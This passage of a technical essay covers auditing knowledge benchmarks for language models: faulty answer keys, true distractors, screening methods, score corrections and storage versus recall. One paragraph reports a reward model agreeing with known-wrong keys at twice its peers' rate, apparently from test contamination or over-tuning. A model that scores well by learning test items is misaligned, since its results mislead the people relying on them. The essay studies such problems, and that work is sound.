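- Some answers were never right. WebQSP answers "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" with 2005.
- Some were out of date. WebQSP still names Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as Peru's current president.
- Some lists of answers were incomplete. Dynamic-KGQA asks for an American actress known for a film in which she also starred, and accepts only Lindsay Lohan.
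- Some questions were ambiguous. "What does George Wilson do for a living?" could refer to several athletes or to a character in *The Great Gatsby*.
- Some had no factual answer, such as "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?"

Zhang and colleagues don't say how common each cause was, so their figures are hard to apply to multiple choice. Incomplete lists do less harm in that format, so probably fewer than 43% of the items in a multiple-choice version of these sets would be faulty. The researchers also count simplicity as a weakness, but one of their examples, "What is the area code of Berlin?", is a good question for testing which facts a model knows.

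They then built their own set, KGQAGen-10k. GPT-4.1 wrote each question from a small piece of Wikidata, together with an answer and a database query. A program ran the query and kept the question if the result matched the answer, which left 10,787 of 15,451 questions. People checked 300 of these and found 289 correct, an error rate of 3.7% (interval 2.1% to 6.4%). Of the 11 failures, two questions contained their own answer and one had additional correct answers. Six rested on false or incoherent facts, including one that described a Costa Rican politician as the architect of the national stadium. The other two came from faults in Wikidata, which the query couldn't expose because it searched the same data.

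Each item needs two checkers because auditors also make mistakes. One of the 11 questions asks which owner of the Shroud of Turin was a dynastic house, and the paper's comment wrongly rejects the House of Savoy on the grounds that it is an individual. The question was still faulty, because its answer list also included people.

### KNIGHT's five criteria

Amanlou and colleagues define a good multiple-choice item by five criteria:

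1. The language is correct and fluent.
2. Exactly one option is correct.
3. No two options mean the same. "New York City" and "NYC" would fail.
4. The key follows from the source material.
5. The question is on the topic.

Experts who did not know which version of the system had written an item checked 100 items per version in each of six groups, made up of three subjects at two levels of difficulty. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several judges, was above 0.82. These are the numbers of faulty items out of 600, with repeated questions as an additional fault:

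| Fault | Passages only | Passages and graph | Passages, graph and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated question | 84 | 75 | 3 |
| Not exactly one correct answer | 30 | 36 | 12 |
| Overlapping options | 26 | 27 | 13 |
| Key does not follow from the source | 61 | 46 | 31 |
| Off topic | 28 | 155 | 36 |

The graph led to some off-topic questions, and the filter removed most of them. After filtering, 2% of items lacked a single correct answer, with an interval from 1.1% to 3.5%. The paper reports that fewer than 5% of items had any fault, but this contradicts its own counts, which include a group of history questions where 10 of 100 were off topic.

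The filter is a language model with a checklist, and the criterion for correct answers is "Is exactly one option marked as correct?" Any properly formatted item meets that criterion, even if three of its options are true. Items had to meet all five criteria, so the drop from 36 to 12 probably came from the other four, or from the model applying this one more strictly than its wording requires. Test makers who copy the method should ask about each option separately, "Is this a correct answer to the question?"

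### Using strong models to find wrong keys

People can check only a sample of the questions, so test makers need less laborious ways to flag likely errors in the rest for people to review. They still need the random sample to estimate the error rate, because the flagged questions are the most suspicious ones.

Stronger models normally choose the key more often than weaker ones. When the key is wrong, the pattern tends to reverse. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such reversals in the replies of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven tests. Item response theory, which comes from the study of human exams, describes each item by a curve:

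> P(the model chooses the key) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

The model's ability is *θ*, the item's difficulty is *b*, and *a* sets how steep the curve is. The function σ rises from 0 to 1, so the curve runs from *c* for very weak models to *d* for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted two curves to each item, one with *d* = 1 and one with *d* = 0, and flagged the item if the second fitted better.

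They flagged 874 items, and 81% of these had a wrong or debatable key, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong key. Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models rejected the key did nearly as well (79% of the top 874 and 91.5% of the top 200), so most test makers don't need the curves. But GPT-5.4 judged which keys were wrong after comparing the judgements of several strong models. If strong models share a mistake, this check would mark a correct key as wrong.

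Models often make the same mistakes, so their agreement against the key does not prove it wrong. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, gave three models 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. On 134 of them, every readable reply named the same option, which was not the key. But when two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the replies between questions. The researchers therefore treat the 134 questions only as candidates for error and leave people to judge them. They also warn against filling in unreadable replies. An early version of their program replaced these with the key, and fixing this multiplied the number of unanimous conflicts with the key by eleven.

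In a test with tempting distractors, several models may well give the same popular wrong answer, such as Sydney as Australia's capital. The screen also misses a wrong key if the models have learned the same error from the web. It finds wrong keys more easily than mislabelled distractors, since models that have learned that both Poland and Austria are right may still mostly choose Poland. Mislabelled distractors are easier to find among items on which strong models split between two options.

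As a model improves, label errors make up a growing share of its apparent mistakes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that, on a set of difficult photographs, 42–48% of the five most accurate models' errors were on images flagged as mislabelled. Reviewers can sort apparent mistakes into the categories used in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026): the model is wrong, the marking rejected a correct answer, or the question or its reference answer is faulty.

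### Judges that can say "undetermined"

A language model with access to sources can check each option against them. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, built such a judge to check facts that other models had stated. For each triple, a program searches the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents, and picks the ten most relevant passages. Gemma 4, an open Google model, then labels the triple as supported by the passages, contradicted by them or undetermined. If the passages conflict, the label must be "undetermined". The model's labels matched a person's on 80% of 200 triples.

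Two controls are more useful for test makers. The judge accepted 91.5% of triples taken from Wikipedia articles, but only 2.2% of 3,065 triples in which the researchers had replaced the object with another entity's object for the same relation, a standard way to make distractors. Giordano and Razniewski count these altered triples as false, but some may be true by accident, so part of the 2.2% could be correct verdicts.

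A distractor may be true even if the judge doesn't accept it. The judge accepted only 56% of the triples that came from web documents. It didn't accept the rest, mostly because the search missed the relevant passage or the triple was poor. In one case, the passages placed a college in Kolkata, and the judge could not determine whether it was in Rajarhat, which is part of the city. Suppose that 3% of distractors are true and that test makers discard every one the judge accepts. About 0.3% of the remaining distractors would be true if the judge recognised 91.5% of the true ones, but 1.3% would be if it recognised only 56%. The lower recognition rate may be more realistic, because facts missing from the graph are often poorly documented elsewhere. Test makers should keep the distractors that the sources contradict and have a person check the undetermined ones.

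### Guessing the key without the question

Test makers can check whether the options alone reveal the answer by training a small classifier on the options from part of the set and testing it on the rest. On LAMA's continent questions, such a classifier would quickly learn to pick Antarctica.

Simple rules for choosing an answer provide a baseline. On Ovcharov's Ukrainian law questions, always choosing the option with the most words scored 30.1%, the first option (A) 28.9%, and the longest option 27.8%. A language model that saw only the options scored 38.3%, well above all three, so length and position explain little of its success. A score well below chance is also a warning. After Ovcharov had the distractors rewritten, the score from the options alone fell to 16.8%, which means that the options still contained clues, but these now pointed away from the correct answer.

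A model that guesses the correct answer from the choices alone may have worked out the question, in which case it has more or less answered the item and the item isn't at fault. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, therefore ask the model to guess the missing question as well as the answer. They count the item as having a shortcut if the model picks the correct answer but guesses a different question. For example, given four Ugandan cities, a model might use its knowledge of Uganda to infer a question about the capital, or it might pick Kampala as the odd one out without using that knowledge.

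Balepur and colleagues also had models check items against 19 rules for writing exam questions. The best judge agreed with people on 82% of verdicts for language-model tests, but calling every item flawless would have agreed on 74%. Its kappa was 0.53, so these judges can flag items for review but can't approve them. The rules still helped catch the side effects of repairs. For example, some of the extra distractors a model wrote for MMLU-Pro were also correct.

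### What mislabelled distractors do to the score

An audit gives the probability *e* that a distractor is true. Let *k* be the number of distractors per item, and suppose for now that each is true independently of the others. An item has no second true answer with probability (1 − *e*)^*k*, so the share of affected items is:

> 1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*

Now take a model that knows every fact and chooses at random among the true options. If *j* distractors are true, it picks the key with probability 1/(*j* + 1). Its expected score is the average of this over all values of *j*:

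> Σ C(*k*, *j*) *e*^*j* (1 − *e*)^(*k* − *j*) ÷ (*j* + 1)

C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* of the *k* distractors. Since C(*k*, *j*) ÷ (*j* + 1) equals C(*k* + 1, *j* + 1) ÷ (*k* + 1), the sum becomes a binomial series with only its first term missing, and simplifies to:

> highest expected score = (1 − (1 − *e*)^(*k* + 1)) ÷ ((*k* + 1)*e*)

For small error rates this is close to 1 − *ke*/2, because a knowledgeable model loses an average of half a point on each item with one true distractor.

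| Distractors per item | Error rate per distractor | Items affected | Highest expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% (lower end of the interval) | 4.1% | 97.9% |
| 3 | 3% (6 of 200) | 8.7% | 95.6% |
| 3 | 6.4% (upper end of the interval) | 18% | 90.8% |
| 22 | 1% | 19.8% | 89.7% |

The last row has as many distractors as a typical BEAR item. Each distractor is only a third as likely to be true as in the example of six in 200, but the loss is more than twice as large because there are so many distractors.

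True distractors lower the scores of models that know more. For example, a set might have 100 four-option items, ten of which have one distractor that is also true. A model that knows the key to 95 items and no other relevant fact gets those 95 right and guesses the other five, for an expected score of 96.25. A model that knows all 100 keys and the ten other true answers gets 90 items right and picks the key on about half of the remaining ten, for an expected score of 95. The first model scores higher even though it knows 95 of the facts and the second knows 110.

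A real model doesn't choose between true answers at random. It may choose the better-known answer more often, or the one that Wikidata lists if its training text repeats Wikidata. In the example with 8.7% of items affected, a model that always chose the key would score 100%, and one that chose another true answer whenever the options included one would score 91.3%.

### When errors come in clusters

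True distractors are seldom independent. If a graph lacks most of a person's employers, several of them may end up in the same item. The table compares independence with the two extremes, for the same error rate:

| Arrangement of the true distractors | 3 distractors, 3% true: affected items | Highest score | 22 distractors, 1% true: affected items | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never two in one item | 9.0% | 95.5% | 22.0% | 89.0% |
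| Independent | 8.7% | 95.6% | 19.8% | 89.7% |
| All or none of an item's distractors | 3.0% | 97.8% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

Assuming independence is thus close to the most pessimistic choice. It makes little difference with three distractors, but with 22 it can overstate the loss by up to nine points. Test makers can avoid the assumption by auditing whole items and counting the true options in each.

The interval is also too narrow if it ignores clustering within items. The 200 distractors in the example come from about 67 items. If errors within an item have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 distractors carry as much information as 143 independent ones, and the interval widens from 1.4–6.4% to 1.2–7.3%.

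A single error rate also hides differences between relations. The average could be 3% even if almost no items about capitals are wrong and more than 10% of items about employers are. In that case, test makers should calculate the highest score for each relation and average the results, weighted by the number of items.

### Wrong and outdated keys

A wrong key costs a knowledgeable model more than a true distractor does. If the right answer is among the other options, the model chooses it and gets no credit. If it is not, the model has to guess. Let *w* be the share of wrong keys, *m* the highest expected score on items with a right key, and *g* the model's chance of hitting a wrong key. The highest expected score for the whole set is:

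> (1 − *w*)*m* + *wg*

With four options, *g* lies between 0 and 0.25. BEAR's makers could not confirm 4% of keys. If that share of keys were wrong, the 95.6% limit given earlier would fall to between 91.8% and 92.8%.

Close distractors push *g* towards zero. If the answer key still lists Los Gatos as Roku's headquarters, a program that picks nearby cities as distractors may well include San Jose, the current answer.

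Outdated answer keys also favour models with older training data. A model whose training text ended in 2015 would match WebQSP's answer about the president of Peru. Test makers can prevent this by including a date in the question. For questions already in use, they can recheck the answers for relations that change over time before each new round of tests.

Errors in answer keys tend to spread because new tests reuse old items. Land and Bikel traced some of the errors they found to older question sets whose mistakes later tests had copied. Publishing corrections with each item's identifier helps others remove the same errors, and correcting the Wikidata entry keeps the error out of future tests.

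An answer key known to be wrong can reveal that a model has learned the test itself. Land and Bikel flagged wrong keys in tests of preferred replies, then compared how often reward models, which rate other models' replies during training, agreed with those keys. One model agreed with 78% of them, while its peers averaged 38%. It may have seen the items in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such tests, but we can't tell which from the replies alone.

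### Repairing the items and adjusting the score

Test makers should repair known errors before adjusting the score for undetected ones. If they saved each model's replies, they can correct a wrong answer key and re-mark the replies without rerunning the models. If an item has two true options, they can accept both, but a blind guess is then right half the time. They can avoid this by dropping the item, or keep the item by replacing the unintended true option, which requires a new run.

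Auditors should repair faulty items whether a favoured model got them right or wrong. If they repaired only the items it got wrong, the corrections could raise its score but never lower it, and items on which it matched a wrong key would stay uncorrected. Repairs can also change model rankings. Balepur and colleagues found that removing items with writing errors changed rankings more than removing random items did.

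An adjustment can cover the errors that remain. Putting the highest expected score *m* in place of 100% in the correction for guessing gives the share of items that the model knows:

> (*p* − *c*) ÷ (*m* − *c*)

Here *p* is the model's score and *c* is the score from blind guessing. With three distractors, *c* stays at 25% however many of them are true, because only one option is marked correct. A score of 80% becomes 73% after the ordinary correction and 78% when *m* is 95.6%. The interval for *m*, from 90.8% to 97.9%, gives corrected scores from 84% down to 75%.

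Like the ordinary correction, the adjusted score assumes that a model either knows an item fully or doesn't know it at all. It gives too much credit to a model that knows only the keyed answers, because that model never loses marks to distractors that are also true. A raw score of 98% would become 103%, but a model can't know more than 100% of the items. Such a result means that either the model chooses the keyed answer over other true answers more often than chance, or the audit overestimated the error rate. Test makers should therefore publish the raw score and the audit counts beside any adjusted score.

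## What a score shows about a model's knowledge

Even a score corrected for guessing and label errors leaves open what it means for a model to "know" a fact. A right answer about Uganda's capital could support any of four claims, and each needs a different kind of item:

| Claim | Item that tests it | How a model could pass without the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition: the model picks out the fact among options | "What is the capital of Uganda?" with four capitals | It rules out the other three |
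| Recall: the model produces the fact without seeing it | The same question without options | It names Uganda's largest city |
| Rejection: the model rejects a denial of the fact | True or false: "Kampala is not the capital of Uganda." | It answers "false" to everything |
| Consistency: the model gives the same answer under rewording | Several wordings, each in a new conversation | It always gives the same wrong answer |

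Lettered options and BEAR's ranked sentences test recognition, because the right answer is among the choices. Luo and colleagues found lower scores for short answers, which suggests that recall is harder.

Corrupted triples test only indirectly whether a model can reject falsehoods, because it can rule out Thimphu as Uganda's capital by knowing that Thimphu is in Bhutan. To reject "Kampala is not the capital of Uganda", it must know that Kampala is the capital. Test makers can produce such denials by adding "not" to a template. They should pair each denial with the plain statement and give credit only when the model judges both correctly, since a model can accept nearly all true statements and still fail to reject false ones, as Llama 3.1 did in Korean on SWORD. Under this rule, blind guessing scores 25%.

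### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate facts that a model never learned (empty shelves) from facts that it stores but can't reach (lost keys). They had Gemini 2.5 Pro build most of the test:

1. It read the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages and marked names, dates, places and other entities.
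2. It chose entities that the preceding text pins down to one answer without making them easy to guess. About a third of these candidates passed further checks, and the researchers kept a balanced sample of 5,000.
3. It wrote questions about each fact and answered them with the help of Google Search. If any question turned out to have several answers, the researchers dropped the whole fact.
4. People checked the 237 facts on which four strong models all failed at least one question, and removed 43 of them. This left 2,150 facts.

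One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Each fact has ten questions:

- Two test storage. The model sees the Wikipedia text up to the answer, and either completes the sentence or answers a question about it.
- Four test recall. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, and two reverse questions ask for the band.
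- Four repeat the recall questions with four options each.

The researchers asked every question eight times and counted it as passed if more than half of the gradable replies were right. A model stores a fact if it passes either storage question, and knows a fact if it passes all four recall questions. They tested recall with and without thinking, which means letting the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. These are some of the results for 13 models, the newest of them from late 2025:

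| Model | Stored | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.5% | 14.6% |

The strongest models stored nearly everything in the test but failed to recall a quarter to a third of it without thinking. Part of that gap comes from the counting rule. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, it would appear to store 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but to know only 0.9⁴ = 66% of them, even though it did equally well on both kinds of question.

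The direct questions give a fairer comparison, because they have the same answers as the storage questions. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it stored, so about 17% were inaccessible, compared with 35% under the full rule. Even 17% may be too high, because some of the "stored" facts could be good guesses. For example, a passage that names a Scottish band and three of its members narrows the choice of bassist.

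The results on direction are more convincing. GPT-5 passed the reverse questions for 74% of its stored facts, compared with 83% for the direct ones. When the questions came with options, the reverse ones were no harder than the direct ones for any of the 13 models, and easier for nine. The models could therefore recognise answers that they couldn't produce. However, the options may have helped more in one direction. In the printed example, the reverse question mentions Friends Again as the musicians' former band, and Friends Again is one of the options, so a reader can rule it out.

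Popularity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed fifth and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed fifth. A test that samples mostly popular subjects can therefore miss a recall problem.

With thinking, models trained to think recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. Thinking also reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from nine points to two. Two scores on the same open questions can therefore differ because only one run allowed thinking, so test makers should publish whether it was allowed.

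### Why these facts did not come from triples

Calderon and colleagues deliberately avoided triples because they wanted facts as people write them, including some that don't fit a simple relation. One of their questions asks what condition caused Erika Nordby to spend two hours without a heartbeat before she was revived. A knowledge graph is unlikely to have a relation that covers this.

This is a good reason if the aim is to cover more kinds of fact, but a weaker one if the aim is to separate storage from recall, because test makers could also do that with triples. They would need a passage that states the fact, which the subject's Wikipedia page often has. Some facts in the test are already close to triples, such as the one that links a band to its bassist.

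Giving up triples also takes more work, because one checked template no longer covers a whole relation. Each fact needs its own wording, distractors and search for other right answers, and these steps eliminated more than half of the 5,000 sampled facts.

Reverse questions made from triples often have many answers. For example, many people can share a birthplace. Facts from free text have the same problem, so Gemini sometimes had to add a detail, such as the director of a film that premiered at a festival, so that a reverse question had only one answer. Test makers who use a graph can take this detail from a second triple, as Li did.

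### Asking for everything a model knows

All these questions test only facts that somebody thought to ask about, a limitation Giordano and Razniewski call availability bias. In *Beyond Questions*, they instead gave a model the name of an entity and asked it to list every fact it could about that entity as triples. They told the model to return an empty list if it had no knowledge of the entity.

They drew 10,000 entities at random from Wikipedia and collected reference texts for each. A second model extracted about 110 reference triples per entity from these texts. Between September and October 2026, they tested 20 models on 500 of the entities and calculated two shares:

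- Precision is the share of the model's triples that the reference texts support.
- Recall is the share of the reference triples that follow from the model's list.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 34.9% |

No model exceeded 35% recall, but recall here also depends on how much a model writes, so the models did not necessarily lack the other 65% of the facts. When the researchers raised Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning effort from low to high, its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, even though the model had learned the same facts in both cases. At high effort, it wrote 23 triples per entity instead of 11 and left 15 entities blank instead of 90.

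Successive OpenAI models show the same effect. On a score that combines precision and recall, GPT-5 got 0.165, GPT-5.1 got 0.417 and GPT-5.2 got 0.234, mostly because of changes in recall. OpenAI's models are unlikely to have gained and lost that much knowledge within a few versions, especially since GPT-5 stored 95% of the facts in Calderon and colleagues' test.

Fixed questions are therefore better for testing whether a model can supply a particular fact on request. If GPT-5.4 leaves Obama's birthplace out of a list, a direct question can still show that it has the answer. Open listing is better for finding errors that nobody would think to look for. When asked about the Donald L. Conner House, GPT-5.4 gave the wrong architect and location. A multiple-choice question could have missed the error about the architect if the options had not included the name GPT-5.4 gave.

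Open listing can also show when a model invents facts. Giordano and Razniewski made up 100 entities, such as the "Valdora Strait". GPT-5.4 made claims about 22 of them, compared with 43 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 91 for Llama 4 Scout. An ordinary multiple-choice question can't test for this, because its subject exists and one of its options is right.

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) falls between the two approaches. It has 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten elements, most of them limited to a stated time period. Without thinking, the best model scored below 37% on a measure combining precision and recall. Scores rose sharply when the researchers supplied the Wikipedia page containing the answer, so the main difficulty was recalling the facts rather than arranging them in a list. Because the question defines what belongs in the list, a short reply is better evidence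 of a gap in the model's knowledge than it is in open listing.

### Right once and right every time

An average score says little about consistency. Suppose that a model has an average accuracy of *a* over *m* wordings of each question. If its errors all fall on the same facts, it is right under every wording for a share *a* of the facts. If they are spread as widely as possible, the share is only:

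> 1 − *m*(1 − *a*), or 0 if this is negative

If a test asks about each fact in three wordings, a model that averages 90% could have got anywhere from 70% to 90% of the facts right in all three. Llama-2-13B's 66.9% on BEAR is also an average over three templates, so its share could be anywhere from about 1% to 67%. Test makers can calculate the actual share from the replies they already have.

The best evidence on how consistently current models answer comes from a test that wasn't built from a knowledge graph. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 136 families of four similar questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The researchers ran each question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would get a whole family right on all 16 tries, four per question. The five best models scored 96–98% on a single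 try but averaged 86% when all 16 had to be right. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on all 16.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been independent, it would have answered only 70% of the questions correctly on all 16 tries (0.978¹⁶). Its errors must therefore have fallen mostly on the same few questions. Across the 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on every run, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

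The 86% can't be applied to factual questions, because most of the families involve pictures, few test the recall of facts, and the researchers chose questions that earlier models had failed. The questions in a family can also have different right answers, so they are not just rewordings of one another. The nine best models were right every time on 83–97% of the families without pictures.

The study does show that equal averages do not mean a model answers related questions consistently. Original questions and variants were about equally hard for the 12 best models, yet when one of these models failed any of the four questions in a family, it usually failed only one. Calderon and colleagues' finding that rewording made no significant difference in 104 comparisons also needs caution, because they compared how often a model passed each wording overall. A model can pass two wordings equally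 often while failing on different facts.

### Current models on graph-based questions

There appear to be no published scores from 2026 for the leading models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, on multiple-choice questions made from a knowledge graph. The nearest results differ in format or in what they test:

- Li tested 201 models on obscure facts, but with open questions, fewer than half of them from Wikidata. He treats the results of heavily safety-tuned models as lower bounds, because their refusals can hide tens of points of knowledge.
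- *MultiGlobeQA* (2026) includes Claude Fable 5.1 in a test of geographical questions. The model answered 89.9% of them and got 81.6% of those right, or about 73% of the total. But it received the relevant triples with each question, so the score reflects reasoning and not recall.

High scores on other recognition tests are no substitute, since a model that does well on exam questions may still fail on obscure birthplaces.

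### What the questions leave out

Triples suit named things and fixed relations, so they can record that Kampala is the capital of Uganda but not how it became the capital. A test usually covers only a small part even of the facts that fit into triples. In Giordano and Razniewski's reference triples, the 20 most common relations, including type, occupation and birth date, account for only 15% of the total. This overstates how varied the relations are, because the model that extracted the triples sometimes gave one relation several names, such as "birthDate" and "dateOfBirth". Still, a test with BEAR's 60 relations must omit much of what people write about these entities.

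The selection of subjects narrows the range further. Wang and colleagues limited their Wikidata facts to the years 1800–2023, and a popularity filter removed almost half of the 7,251 subjects in their language category.

Free text covers more, but it is harder to mark. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had three models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked a sample of the claims. The sources supported 68.4% of the sampled claims, contradicted about 1%, and could not settle the other 30.5%. The unsettled claims could be obscure facts or plausible inventions. Graph-based questions mostly avoid this problem because test makers choose only facts with recorded answers.

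An answer key made from a knowledge graph can go out of date. A Wikidata copy from January 2022, like the one behind BEAR, would give Kazakhstan's capital as Nur-Sultan, but the city became Astana again that September. A program that compares only names would mark the newer answer wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports how often models lose marks for up-to-date answers because the key is old, with rates above 20% for recent models on time-sensitive questions from popular factual tests. The problem is smaller for a random set of subjects. When Giordano and Razniewski classified 100 of their entities, they judged that only 25 had facts that were likely to change.

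Adding a date to a question keeps the answer key valid but can make the question harder. In *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025), models often gave the right current answer with the wrong date, and requiring both lowered their scores by 21.7% on average. A model that can name a country's president may therefore fail a question about who held the office in June 2020. Test makers who add dates to their questions should report the scores on those questions separately.
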